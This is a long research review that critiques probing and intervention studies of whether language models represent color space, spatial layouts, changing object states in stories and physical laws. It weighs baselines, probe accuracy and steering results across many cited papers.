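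Loyola and colleagues also compared how each model arranges the same colors in two languages. The scores ranged from about 0.15 to 0.7. The average score was 0.56 to 0.71 at layer 0, depending on the model, and 0.29 to 0.56 at the last layer. The researchers conclude that the models learn a geometry of color language that is partly universal but only weakly tied to perception.

The gap between 0.2 and 0.7 exaggerates the contrast, because CKA depends on how many colors go into it. Each table includes comparisons of every color with itself, which always agree and count for more in a small table. Mistral's last-layer alignment with CIELAB was 0.05 with up to 1,000 English descriptions and 0.10 with only 122. Comparisons between languages also use small sets, since some languages have only about 200 descriptions. Languages also borrow color words from each other ("navy" appears among the Portuguese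 names), which makes the vectors similar for reasons unrelated to color. Agreement at layer 0 is probably still higher between languages than with CIELAB, whose best score with 122 descriptions was 0.26. Estimating the gap fairly would require a baseline that shuffles the colors of one language.

The choice of tokens and names changed the results as much as the choice of model did. These are the highest alignments with CIELAB in any layer, for the plain English descriptions:

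| Model | Average of all tokens | Last token only | With a basic color word | Without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.07 |

Pooling combines a name's tokens into one vector. Studies of places usually use only the last token. For colors, using only the last token nearly eliminates the alignment in Mistral and the smaller Gemma but slightly raises it in Llama and Qwen. Anyone who tested only Mistral's last token would conclude that the model has almost no color geometry.

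Vectors for names that include a basic color word, such as "bright red", matched CIELAB three to four times as well as vectors for names like "dull teal" or "shark skin". Loyola and colleagues suggest that basic words evoke standard categories. A simpler explanation is that two names containing "green" share a token, which makes their average vectors similar, and they also describe similar colors. A table recording only which names share a word would therefore match CIELAB to some extent, and its score would be a useful baseline.

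The invented names have the opposite problem, which is that they limit how high any model can score. They include the French for "girlfriend" and the German for "at Jacob's well". No reader could tell from these names which color the user had in mind, so it's unfair to penalize a model for not knowing.

### Good decoding with poor geometry

In the same models, linear probes distinguished warm colors from cool ones with up to 96.7% accuracy, at layer 6 of Mistral. Llama reached 95.0% and Qwen 90.8%. Guessing would get 50%, and the task requires only coarse information about hue.

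High accuracy and low alignment are compatible because a probe needs only one useful direction, while CKA counts all of them. Suppose the activations vary in just two unrelated ways. One separates warm from cool, with a variance of 1, and the other separates everyday names from fanciful ones, with a variance of 9. A probe can read the first and ignore the second, so it makes no mistakes. But most of the distance between two names now comes from their style. With the simplest version of CKA, which uses plain dot products as similarities, the alignment with a reference that contains only warm and cool is

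$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1^2 + 9^2}} \approx 0.11.$$

This is in the range Loyola and colleagues measured. They also found that alignment fell in layers where a few directions accounted for most of the variation, as one would expect if those directions represent something other than color.

They argue for a closer link between alignment and probe accuracy, saying that probes do best exactly where alignment peaks. Their own figures don't quite fit this, since Mistral's probe did best at layer 6 but its alignment with the English descriptions peaked at layer 0. Of 120 correlations between measures of geometry and probe accuracy, 12.5% were statistically significant, compared with about 5% expected by chance. Alignment and probe accuracy do both tend to decline toward the output, so some of the color information probably fades or becomes harder to read there.

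### What a low score can mean

A low alignment score is good evidence of a poor representation only if probes also fail on names whose color people agree about. Mistral's early layers don't meet that condition, because they separate warm from cool colors almost perfectly. A finer test, such as predicting all three CIELAB coordinates for new color words, would show how much more color information these layers contain.

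The reference may also be the problem. In *Beyond Color Geometry*, Igali and Shamoi (2026) used a reference based on a survey of 2,496 people, in which a color can belong partly to several of 86 named categories. They tested 11 vision models, not language models. After they removed whatever CIELAB distance could explain, the models' agreement with the survey still reached 0.47. The best models were those trained to fill in missing parts of images, well ahead of CLIP, which learns to match images with captions. Yet Igali and Shamoi mention an earlier study that used people's similarity ratings as the reference and found CLIP the closest to human judgments. The two studies tested different models, but which model looks most human seems to depend partly on the human data used.

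Language models most likely represent how people name colors. Predicting text depends on which colors people call "navy" and what else they say about navy, but seldom on how far navy is from teal. Word statistics could still produce some of the geometry of perceived color, much as they arrange the months in a circle. But the resulting representation would follow the boundaries between color names, which CIELAB does not have.

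Russian can help test whether a model represents color naming or perception, because it has separate basic words for dark blue (*siniy*) and light blue (*goluboi*). CIELAB puts the same distance between a dark and a light blue chip whatever language the observer speaks. If a model represents naming, the two chips' names should be further apart in Russian than in English, compared with other pairs of colors. The perceptual reference might also need to change with the language. Loyola and colleagues cite evidence that Russian speakers see a sharper boundary between the two blues, so an average taken from English speakers may be slightly wrong for them.

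## Do models build the spatial layouts that a text describes?

A model may have been trained on thousands of texts about Lisbon, the year 1926 or navy blue, so it could answer questions about them from memory. Researchers can rule this out by making up a room and describing it in the prompt. That description is then the model's only source for where, say, a stapler is.

### What a description leaves open

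Suppose a text states that the cup is left of the book and the book is left of the lamp. If $x$ is an object's position from left to right, the text fixes only

$$x_{\text{cup}} < x_{\text{book}} < x_{\text{lamp}}.$$

The positions 0, 1 and 2 fit this description, and so do 0, 1 and 50. The text implies that the cup is left of the lamp, but not which of the two gaps is larger. If the text said only that the cup and the book are both left of the lamp, even the order of the cup and the book would be open.

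A probe trained to predict positions 0, 1 and 2 is scored against equal spacing, which the experimenter chose, so a model that represents the objects in the right order but with unequal gaps would lose points. A fairer test would check whether the probe orders each pair of objects correctly, counting only the pairs whose order the text determines.

A test can also be too easy. If the question only repeats a relation from the text, a model can answer it by remembering the word "left", without representing the objects' positions. Evidence of a layout has to come from something the model can't get from that word alone, such as the relation between the cup and the lamp.

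### One sentence, one preposition

Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, gave Llama-3.2-3B sentences such as "The cup is above the table", built from 61 household objects and six relations (above, below, left, right, in front and behind). A linear probe on the activation at the end of the sentence identified the relation with 100% accuracy at all three layers they report. But the sentence states the relation, so a probe given only a list of its words would also score 100%. In Garg's terms, the floor equals the ceiling, so the score is not evidence that the model represents anything beyond the preposition.

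The researchers also argue that the probe's six directions are arranged like physical space. The directions lie almost entirely in three dimensions, and within those dimensions, all three pairs of opposite relations are within about 12° of exact opposites at layer 24. In the full activation space, "left" and "right" are 15° from being exact opposites, but "above" and "below" are 63° away, and "in front" and "behind" are 84° away, which is close to unrelated. Much of the arrangement therefore appears only after projection onto the three dimensions.

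Representations of spatial relations also seem to combine by addition. In a two-dimensional version of the subspace, the sum of the average activations for "above" and "right" was only 7° from the average for "diagonally above and to the right". But that phrase contains both words, so a simple average of word vectors would give a similar result.

The steering experiment goes further by testing the model's output. Tehenan and colleagues added one of the directions to the activation at the end of the prompt and asked the model where the object was. In 100 attempts per relation, the answer matched the added direction every time for "above", "below" and "left", 79 times for "right", 62 times for "in front" and only 5 times for "behind". They suggest that "in front of" is hard to steer because it is spread over several tokens. That doesn't explain why "behind", a single word, did much worse, or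 why "to the left of", which also has several words, never failed.

These interventions show that the directions affect the answer, but a direction that only made the word "left" more likely would pass the same test. A better test would shift the model's representation of the cup from the right of the book to the left, then ask where the book is relative to the cup. If the intervention moved the cup within a layout, the model should answer "right".

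The study also reports that the objects' own activations cluster by position, which would be better evidence because it links a position to an object. But the paper doesn't make clear which token it used for the first object. In "The cup is above the table", the model processes "cup" before it reaches "above", so the activation at "cup" can't contain the cup's position.

### Combining several relations

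Longer descriptions make the preposition less useful. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used descriptions of 3 to 10 sentences. In one example, D is behind C, B is left of A, C is behind B, and E is right of D. The model must choose E's position relative to A.

The intended answer is "behind", which follows from treating every relation as a step of one unit, so that the steps to the left and right cancel out. But the text gives no distances. If E is further to the right of D than B is to the left of A, then E is to the right of A as well as behind it. Of the four options, "behind", "right and behind" and "left and behind" are all consistent with the text, and only "left and front" is impossible.

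The probes had to predict the relative position under the same assumption of equal steps. For the English descriptions, $R^2$ reached 0.37 in the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and 0.38 in the instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B. These scores could be low because the target is unfair, but even this much accuracy could come from counting words. In the example, one "left", one "right" and two uses of "behind" add up to two steps behind, which is the exact target. A reader could get this total without keeping track of which object is which.

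Counting doesn't always work, because the published procedure places each new object next to a randomly chosen earlier one, and some sentences therefore have no bearing on the question. But the steps are independent and equally variable, so the variance that a simple count explains is

$$R^2 = \frac{\text{average number of relevant sentences}}{\text{average number of sentences}} \approx \frac{2.76}{6.5} \approx 0.42.$$

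This is slightly higher than the probes' scores. An and colleagues don't report a baseline of this kind, so their result for relations is not evidence of a layout.

The second task is fairer because the text determines every coordinate. Each description starts at (0, 0, 0) and gives instructions such as "Move forward by 3 units", along with rotations, reflections and changes of scale. Linear probes recovered only part of the position, with an $R^2$ of 0.40 for Qwen and 0.39 for Llama and an average error of about 1.8 units. In a third task, the models had to give the final direction after a series of turns. $R^2$ was about zero at every layer, and the models did no better than chance.

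The researchers also copied activations from a prompt with one changed instruction, such as "move right" instead of "move left", into a run with the original prompt. This shifted the answers toward the changed route's destination, most strongly when they copied layers 14 to 18. Those layers therefore influence the answer, but the copied activations could encode the changed word as well as the changed position. Copying activations between prompts that reach the same position by different instructions would help to separate these effects. If only the position mattered, the answer should stay the same.

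Only 12% to 18% of the features the researchers found with sparse autoencoders overlapped between tasks. This is some evidence against the model using a single layout for all three tasks. But the researchers trained separate autoencoders for each task, which could have reduced the overlap.

### North in a rotated world

Applying direction words correctly to a scene could also show that a model has learned more than the preposition. Patel and Pavlick tested this with GPT-2 and GPT-3, using the models' answers, not their activations. Each scene was a grid of zeros with a single 1, and its label was a word for the position of the 1. They gave the model 20 labeled grids and asked it to label a new one.

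To rule out memorized links between grids and words, they also rotated the labels. "North" might now mean the right-hand side, but "south" was still opposite it. In a third version they assigned the labels at random, which destroyed these relations. They then tested words that the examples had left out. For instance, a model might see north, east and northeast and have to label south, west and southwest. For colors, it saw the red, green and blue values of some named colors and had to name others from a different part of color space. GPT-3's scores were:

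| Test | Original | Rotated | Random labels | Guessing among the right kind of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New grids, spatial words | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| New grids, compass directions | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Words not in the examples, spatial | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Words not in the examples, compass | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Words not in the examples, colors | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.00 |

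The GPT-2 models did little or no better than guessing. GPT-3 did about as well in rotated worlds as in the original ones, so it must have used relations between the words, such as north being opposite south, and not just recalled labeled grids from its training data.

The scoring was generous, however, because it accepted part of the correct answer, such as "red" for "deep tuscan red". When the researchers required the exact answer, GPT-3's score for compass directions missing from the examples fell from 0.30 to 0.10, below the 0.13 expected from guessing. GPT-3 also failed to combine directions, scoring 0.12 on directions such as northeast after examples of only north, south, east and west.

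The test shows that relations between words, which a model can learn from text, can help it use a new space. Each grid contains only one object, so the test doesn't measure whether a model can arrange several objects relative to one another. GPT-3 dates from 2020, so its low scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

### One grid in six formats

The preposition can't explain a representation that stays the same when the wording changes. *From Text to Space* (Martorell, 2025) tested for such a representation by asking Llama models to move an agent one step at a time toward a goal on a 5×5 grid. The prompt described the grid in one of six formats: two with coordinates, two that drew the grid in symbols or words, and two in prose. All six contained the same information and specified every position.

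The format made a large difference. The 8-billion-parameter model reached the goal in 66% of trials with its best coordinate format, but in only 30% with its best drawing or prose format. The largest model, with 90 billion parameters, reached it in 98% of trials with the same coordinate format. The two largest models reached it in at least 74% of trials with every format.

A model given coordinates can succeed by comparing the numbers, without building a layout. If the agent's $x$ is smaller than the goal's, moving right brings it closer. A drawing is a better test because the model has to work out the columns from the order of the tokens, and two vertically adjacent cells are a whole row apart in the text.

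Linear probes could read the agent's and goal's positions from the 8-billion-parameter model in every format. But a probe trained on one format usually failed on another, with a strongly negative $R^2$, although it did less badly between two similar formats. Most of what the probes read therefore depended on how the prompt presented the grid.

Martorell did find exceptions among individual units. The activity of 448 units correlated with the agent's horizontal position in all six formats, and the activity of 258 correlated with its vertical position. Both counts were far higher than in a shuffled control. These units are the study's best evidence for an abstract representation of position, since a coordinate, a drawn symbol and a sentence have few words in common. However, no unit tracked a particular cell in every format.

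However, the position units didn't seem necessary for reaching the goal. With them silenced, the model succeeded in 62% of trials, compared with 59% when intact. Silencing 286 other units, which predicted in all six formats whether a move would bring the agent closer, lowered the success rate only to 55%. The model may hold the same information elsewhere, and the experiment used only a coordinate format, where comparing numbers is enough. Repeating it with drawn grids would be a stronger test.

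### A grid without direction words

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, used no direction words. They assigned unrelated words such as "apple", "sand" and "math" to the points of a 4×4 grid, then generated a random walk in which each word was next to the previous one on the grid. The prompt contained only this sequence, so it showed which words were neighbors but not which way was up or how far apart they were.

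As the walk got longer, Llama-3.1-8B's average activations for the words came to resemble the grid when plotted along their two largest principal components. The researchers measured this with the Dirichlet energy,

$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\|h_i - h_j\|^2,$$

where $h_i$ is the average activation for word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if two words are neighbors and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when neighbors have similar activations. Unlike a score for exact coordinates, it uses only relations that a long enough walk reveals.

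Other experiments produced rings and honeycombs. When a prompt placed the days of the week on a ring in a scrambled order, the usual order from training remained in the two largest components and the new ring appeared in the next two.

This result rules out the preposition, but there is another simple explanation. Suppose ten words on a ring start with unrelated vectors $e_i$, and attention adds the average of each word's two neighbors:

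$$h_i = e_i + \tfrac12\,(e_{i-1} + e_{i+1}).$$

A wave that repeats $k$ times around the ring is then multiplied by $1 + \cos(2\pi k/10)$, which is 1.81 for the slowest wave, 1.31 for the next and zero for the fastest. The slowest waves become the strongest, so a plot of the two largest components shows a ring. Co-occurrence produces circles of months in the same way, but here the statistics come from the prompt. The arrangement is correct, but the model could have produced it just by mixing in nearby words.

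The important question is whether the model uses the arrangement. Park and colleagues found that the energy reached its minimum shortly before the model became good at predicting a valid next word. A model could also make these predictions by copying a word that had followed the current one earlier, but simple formulas for memorization didn't match the way accuracy rose. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026), which used a 6×6 grid and a condition designed to detect copying, also suggests that copying isn't the whole explanation.

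*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could use the grid for a new task. The paper reproduced the geometry in four open models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. After the walk, the prompt illustrated a rule such as "go two steps down" using only pairs of words, and the model had to apply the rule to another word. The models got about 40% right on a 4×4 grid and did worse on a 5×5 grid. When the prompt stated each word's coordinates, some models exceeded 75% on the smaller grid, so the rule itself wasn't the main difficulty.

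Even predicting the next step became difficult when the walk was in the user's message and the model had to answer in a separate reply. The geometry was just as clear in that format, so its presence wasn't enough for a correct prediction. Lepori and colleagues call such representations largely "inert".

They also tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, two 2025 model families that reason in text before answering. Both did better than the open models when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. The Gemini models usually recognized that the walk came from a grid, and they applied the rules almost perfectly when the prompt stated the coordinates, but they struggled to recover a usable layout from the walk itself.

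## Do models keep track of what is where as a story changes?

When characters in a story move objects, a reader has to update what is where, which the description of an unchanging room doesn't require. Stories about objects in boxes come closer to following an exact rule than places, dates or colors do, because the current contents of the boxes and the next sentence determine the new contents.

### Three rules for seven boxes

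Let $B_k$ be the set of objects in Box $k$. The standard test uses three kinds of sentence, which change the sets as follows:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{put } o \text{ into } k: &\quad B_k \to B_k \cup \{o\}\\
\text{remove } o \text{ from } k: &\quad B_k \to B_k \setminus \{o\}\\
\text{move } o \text{ from } j \text{ to } k: &\quad B_j \to B_j \setminus \{o\}, \quad B_k \to B_k \cup \{o\}
\end{aligned}$$

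All other boxes stay the same. Applied one sentence at a time to the example with the apple and the peach, the rules give:

| Sentence | Box 0 | Box 1 | Box 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening description | apple | peach | clock, jar |
| Put the watch into Box 1 | apple | peach, watch | clock, jar |
| Remove the jar from Box 2 | apple | peach, watch | clock |
| Move the apple in Box 0 to Box 1 | empty | peach, watch, apple | clock |

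The rules also allow a shortcut. Every sentence names the object it affects, so an object ends up wherever the last sentence about it puts it. A reader could find out what is in Box 1 by looking up the last mention of each object, without tracking what the boxes contained along the way. In this example, the three actions could come in a different order without changing the result. A correct answer therefore doesn't show that a model updated the boxes as it read.

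### Beakers and text adventures

In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) looked for changing states in BART and T5, two models that read a whole passage before they write a continuation. The passages came from Alchemy, a dataset that describes seven beakers of colored liquid and then gives instructions to drain, pour or mix them, and from TextWorld, a generator of text adventure games. For Alchemy, the researchers trained a linear probe to read each beaker's current contents from the activations at the words that had described its initial contents. Those activations can reflect later instructions because both models let early words draw on later ones when reading the passage.

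The probe got about 75% of the beakers exactly right, compared with 62.7% for a baseline that assumed nothing had changed. It got all the beakers right in only 7.6% of cases for BART and 14.3% for T5. In TextWorld, it was right about 95% of the time for BART and 97% for T5, compared with 82% for always guessing the most common state.

The researchers also edited the states. They wrote one passage that drained the first beaker and another that drained the second, then copied the second beaker's activations from the second passage into the first. Neither passage said that both beakers were empty, but the model should now behave as if they were. With the edit, 75% of T5's next instructions were possible with both beakers empty, compared with 38% and 29% for the two original passages. BART's figure rose to 58%, from 20% and 16%.

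In his doctoral thesis, *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking*, Toshniwal (2022) questioned whether the model normally uses such states. He trained BART on Alchemy in the same way and had it choose the most probable next instruction from a list of candidates, some of which were impossible given what the beakers contained. BART chose a possible instruction 48% of the time, compared with about 46% for random choice. When he also trained the model to write out the beakers' contents, it chose a possible instruction 70% to 74% of the time.

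This suggests that a probe can read states that have little influence on what the model writes next. It doesn't outright contradict the editing experiment, which used a model trained on computer-generated instructions, while people wrote the Alchemy instructions. Toshniwal's test also had only 100 cases, so it could have missed a small effect.

Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, found a more basic problem, which is that most of the Alchemy data is easy to predict. Each instruction affects at most two of the seven beakers, so most beakers still have their initial contents when the probe reads them. Many of the others are empty, which can be predicted from an instruction such as "Drain the fourth beaker" without knowing what the beaker held. These two kinds of cases make up 87.6% of the data. The probe was right on 86.8% of them but on only 3.1% of the rest.

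The same problem weakens the editing experiment, because both passages ended by draining a beaker. The copied activations might have marked only that the second beaker had been drained, and the model could have avoided that beaker without tracking amounts or colors.

### A test that is harder to guess

Kim and Schuster designed the box test to prevent such guesses. They chose ordinary objects that could be in any box, because a model may have learned from recipes that eggs usually end up in a bowl. They left out any instruction that empties a box, so no single word gives away the answer. No test passage shared its pattern of box contents with an example the model had already seen. Each of their 2,200 stories has 12 actions, and they asked about every box at the start and after every action, for a total of 91 questions per story.

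They compared the models with a baseline that picks up to three objects at random from the clauses that mention the box. GPT-3 and Flan-T5 mostly repeated the opening description, so they did well only on boxes whose contents hadn't changed. One version of GPT-3.5 consistently beat the baseline and still named the exact contents more than 25% of the time after seven actions had affected the box. Its accuracy fell only slightly when the examples in the prompt shared almost no words with the test, so it wasn't just copying the examples' phrasing.

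Training on computer code may help models learn this skill. All the GPT-3.5 models, including one not trained on human feedback, did better than the GPT-3 models. OpenAI had trained the GPT-3.5 models on code as well as text. Programs often change the values of variables, so keeping track of those values helps a model predict code. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) later compared related open models, and its results support this explanation. It reports accuracy separately for each number of actions, because a model can answer correctly about an untouched box by copying the opening description.

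### What about the other six boxes?

These tests measure only answers. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues examined the internals of models, mainly CodeLlama-13B (a version of Llama 2 with extra training on code) and Llama-3.1-70B. They wanted to know whether a model updates its representation of every box as it reads or collects what it needs once it sees the question.

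They trained two kinds of linear probe on the activation at the last word of "Box 1 contains the". A global probe predicts which box an object is in, regardless of which box the prompt names. In the example, the global probe for the clock should predict "Box 2". A local probe predicts only whether an object is in the box the prompt names. If the model kept a running record of all the boxes, both probes should work.

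For objects mentioned in the story, the global probes for CodeLlama were right less than 30% of the time, compared with about 12% for guessing among each probe's eight options. The local probes were right nearly 90% of the time. Another set of probes identified which objects the story had mentioned, so the model retains the objects but doesn't seem to sort them by box.

The local probes' accuracy is less impressive than it looks because, with seven boxes, only about one mentioned object in seven is in any given box. A probe that always predicted "no" would be right about 85% of the time. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of accuracy can be misleading and give more informative figures in an appendix. The local probes correctly identified 63% of the objects that were in the box, and 57% of the objects they predicted to be in the box were there.

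These figures still support the main conclusion because they were much lower earlier in the text. At the box number in the question, just before "contains the", only 9% of the objects the probes reported were really in the box. At the box numbers in the earlier actions, the figure was 13%. The model therefore seems to gather the contents of Box 1 only after the question has named it.

Tang and colleagues found that probes read the box's earlier contents best in about the same layers as its final contents, which suggests that the model collects the relevant objects in parallel at that point. If it went through the changes in order, with one layer finding the peach, a later one adding the watch, and a still later one adding the apple, probes for the earlier contents should work best in earlier layers.

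A low probe score can't prove that a model has no record of the other boxes, since the record could be nonlinear or spread over many words. The researchers did check whether information about removed objects builds up from sentence to sentence. Probes could read what had just happened to an object from the model's representations of the words in that sentence, but they did little better than chance when they also had to report all the earlier changes. The model seems to record each change separately, in the sentence that describes it, and to combine these records only when it reaches the question.

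These experiments mostly used prompts without solved examples, on which the models often fail. CodeLlama named the exact contents of a box only 5% of the time after one action, partly because it rarely identified empty boxes as empty. Llama-3.1-70B got 29% right, but with two solved examples in the prompt, it got 91% right after one action and 57% after seven. Tang and colleagues found signs that solved examples can change how a model does the task, so these experiments might not show how a model works when it does the task well.

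### How a model takes the jar out

To add an object, CodeLlama uses much the same method as for the opening description. At each box number, attention collects information about the sentence containing that number. When the question repeats the number, later layers attend to its earlier appearances, find the positions of the objects mentioned there, and copy the objects at those positions. To check that the model passes on positions rather than names, the researchers copied in activations from a story with different objects in a different order. The model then output the objects at the corresponding positions in the story it was given.

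Removing an object is harder to explain because the model has to avoid outputting a word that appears in the story. Tang and colleagues compared stories with and without a sentence such as "Remove the apple from Box 0." The extra sentence raised the model's scores for most of the story's objects, but it raised the apple's score much less, so the apple fell in the ranking. The apple also fell, though by less, when the sentence removed it from a box the question wasn't about.

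This suggests that the model tags the apple as removed without recording which box it came from. Probes found this tag at both the object's name and the box number. When the researchers erased it at the object's name in an early layer, the model named the removed object again, but erasing it at the box number had no effect. The model therefore uses a global tag, meaning "no apple" rather than "no apple in Box 0".

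In the original test, this method always works, because each object is in only one place and a removed object never comes back. Tang and colleagues used the global tag to predict where models would fail, then wrote 300 stories for each of three new cases. The table shows how often each model wrongly left out the object:

| Case | Example | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing an object from a box it isn't in | The hat is in Box 3. Remove the hat from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 84% | 49% |
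| The same kind of object in two boxes | There is a pill in Box 0 and another in Box 3. Remove the pill from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 56% | 27% |
| Bringing an object back | Remove the peach from Box 1. Put the peach in Box 0. What is in Box 0? | 62% | 1% |

The first case is a little unfair, because a person might also assume that the speaker meant the hat in Box 3 and got the number wrong. The case with two pills has no such ambiguity, and both models often failed it. CodeLlama also tends to leave out objects for other reasons, so the error rates alone don't prove that the tag is responsible. Erasing the tag gives better evidence, because it brought back the missing pill in 73% of CodeLlama's failures and 74% of Llama's.

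Llama-3.1-70B almost never failed to track an object that was removed and then put back, so its tag can't be permanent, and a later "put" must be able to override an earlier "remove". In CodeLlama, erasing the tag fixed only 24% of these failures, probably because the model also has to work out which action came last.

### Swaps that don't name the objects

The shortcut of looking up each object's last mention fails when the actions don't name the objects. Suppose A, B and C stand in a row. Swapping the first two gives B, A, C, and then swapping the last two gives B, C, A. In the opposite order, the same swaps give C, A, B. Which objects the second swap moves depends on the first swap.

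Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained small language models on sequences of 100 rearrangements, or permutations, of three or five objects. The models had to give the resulting order after each rearrangement. A model that applied one rearrangement per layer would need about 100 layers, far more than these models have.

The models found a faster way. Two rearrangements in a row are equivalent to a single one, and a model can work out that single one without knowing the starting order. In the example, "swap the first two, then swap the last two" always means "send the first object to the end". Each layer can therefore combine neighboring groups from the layer before. If $h_{t,\ell}$ is the rearrangement stored at position $t$ in layer $\ell$, then

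$$h_{t,\ell} = h_{t-2^{\ell-1},\,\ell-1}\; h_{t,\,\ell-1},$$

where the product means doing the left one first. One layer covers two rearrangements, two layers cover four, and seven layers cover 128. The experiments fit this pattern. The share of correct orders that probes could read grew roughly exponentially with depth, and copying activations between sequences showed that the model's answer depended on the positions that the pattern predicts.

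Some of the models also used a shortcut based on parity. They first worked out whether the number of swaps so far was even or odd, which rules out half of the possible orders, then used the layered method to choose among the rest. These models generally did worse on sequences longer than those in training.

Li, Guo and Andreas found no evidence that any of the models simulated the changes step by step, but their models do combine each action with the ones before it, which Tang and colleagues didn't observe in the box stories. Tang and colleagues suspect this is mainly because the box stories name every object that moves, so a model has little need to combine the changes before it answers. The training also differed, since the permutation models had to give the current order after every action, while general language models only learn to predict text.

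The box test has a harder version that is closer to swapping. Kim and Schuster added the instruction "Move the contents of Box N to Box M", which doesn't say what the contents are. If Box 3 is empty, moving the contents of Box 1 to Box 3, then Box 2 to Box 1, then Box 3 to Box 2 swaps the contents of Boxes 1 and 2. GPT-3.5 beat the random baseline on stories with this instruction, but its advantage shrank quickly as more actions affected a box. A T5 model they trained on the test was nearly perfect on the original stories, but in the new ones it made almost all its mistakes where it had to interpret the new instruction.

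Current frontier models have a similar weakness. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) divides state-tracking problems into four levels, illustrated by what a program can do with a variable: set it once, give it a new value later, update it from its own value (as in x = x + 5), or set it from another variable (as in x = y), which makes swaps possible. Recent Gemini, Claude and GPT models handled the first two levels well. On the other two, accuracy fell sharply as the sequences got longer, and it was close to zero on the hardest problems.

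Moving a named object is like giving a variable a new value, so the original box test belongs at about the second level. A model could get a perfect score on it and still be unable to follow a long series of swaps.

### When the decoder does the tracking

Even stories without swaps can move an object without naming it. If Mary picks up a football in the kitchen and walks to the garden, the football is now in the garden, but the sentence about the walk mentions only Mary. *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* (Liu, 2026) used stories of this kind from bAbI, an older set of reading tests, to try to recover the location of every object after every sentence. Each story has four people, three objects and six rooms.

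Liu took the activation at the end of each sentence from a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters. A linear probe trained to read the objects' locations directly was right only 42.0% of the time. Liu then built a decoder that first works out where each person is and who is holding each object. From these it calculates an object's location $O_t$ after sentence $t$ with a fixed rule:

$$O_t = \begin{cases} \text{the holder's location after sentence } t & \text{if someone is holding the object,}\\ O_{t-1} & \text{if nobody is.}\end{cases}$$

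When a small neural network predicted people and holders from each sentence's activation separately, it got the locations right 46.2% of the time. Accuracy rose to 98.1% when the decoder could also learn which changes each sentence makes likely and choose the best sequence of states for the whole story. It then got every location right throughout 82.8% of the stories.

A control experiment shows that this result is not strong evidence that the language model tracks the football. Liu replaced the activations with the vectors that the model looks up for the words of the current sentence, before any layer has processed them. These vectors contain nothing about earlier sentences, yet the decoder was right 98.5% of the time, slightly more often than with the activations, so it must have tracked the objects itself. Given "Mary went to the garden", it changes Mary's location and keeps everything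 else as it was. In Garg's terms, the floor is as high as the score, as it was for the preposition in "The cup is above the table".

Preventing the decoder from looking ahead doesn't solve the problem, because it can still remember earlier sentences. A version with this memory that used only the story so far was right 97.3% of the time. Even the decoder that scored 46.2% had some memory, because the fixed rule carries an object's last location forward when nobody is holding it. The linear probe that read locations directly had no memory, so its 42.0% is a better guide to what a single activation contains, though that score would need the same control.

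These stories are a good reference because they follow exact rules, but a decoder can learn those rules too. It then only needs information about what happens in each sentence to recover the whole story, so its success doesn't show that the model is tracking the story. A model can also give the correct contents of Box 1 without keeping a running record of the other boxes.

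## How far can these benchmarks stand in for physics?

As with the boxes, a correct answer in physics doesn't show how a network found it, because a network can predict a planet's path without having learned the law behind it. But a known law lets researchers create new tasks and calculate the answers in advance.

### Accurate orbits without a law of gravity

Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on simulated solar systems of up to ten planets. The model predicted positions in new systems with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. A high $R^2$ is easy to get because planets move little between observations, but the model's squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that the planets stay where they are.

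The researchers then asked for something else that follows from Newton's law, the force between a planet and its sun:

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses and $r$ is the distance between them. They fine-tuned the network, which means training it a little further on a new task. For this they used the orbits of our own solar system and gave the true force at 1% of the points. The network's predictions for the other points were poor. The labels themselves were sufficient, because a simple method that knew the true masses, positions and velocities predicted the forces well just by using the two most similar labeled points.

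To find out what law the network had learned instead, they fine-tuned it on forces from about 10,000 solar systems and applied symbolic regression, an automated search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. Five samples of its predictions gave five different formulas, including

$$F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1)) \qquad\text{and}\qquad F \propto \sin\!\left(r + 8569.2 + \tfrac{1}{m_1}\right).$$

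Three of the five equations don't contain the distance. The same search found Newton's law every time when it was run on predictions from the method that was given the true state.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. The formulas alone don't show this, because the fine-tuned network was the same each time and only the sample changed. If its predictions follow no short formula, the search for one will fit different chance patterns in each sample. It is safer to conclude only that the search found nothing like Newton's law.

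The task was also partly unfair, because positions alone don't determine the force. A light planet follows the same path around a heavy sun whatever its own mass, but the force on it is proportional to that mass. The researchers made up for this by revealing two forces from each test system. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose paths depend on both masses. The search then returned $F \propto m_1/e^r$, which correctly falls with distance but is still wrong.

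### Testing what a network assumes

The inductive-bias probe, which Vafa and colleagues introduced in the same study, goes beyond force to test whether a network relies on the true state when it has little data. Every learning method has to fill in what its examples leave open, and its inductive bias is its tendency to do so in one way rather than another.

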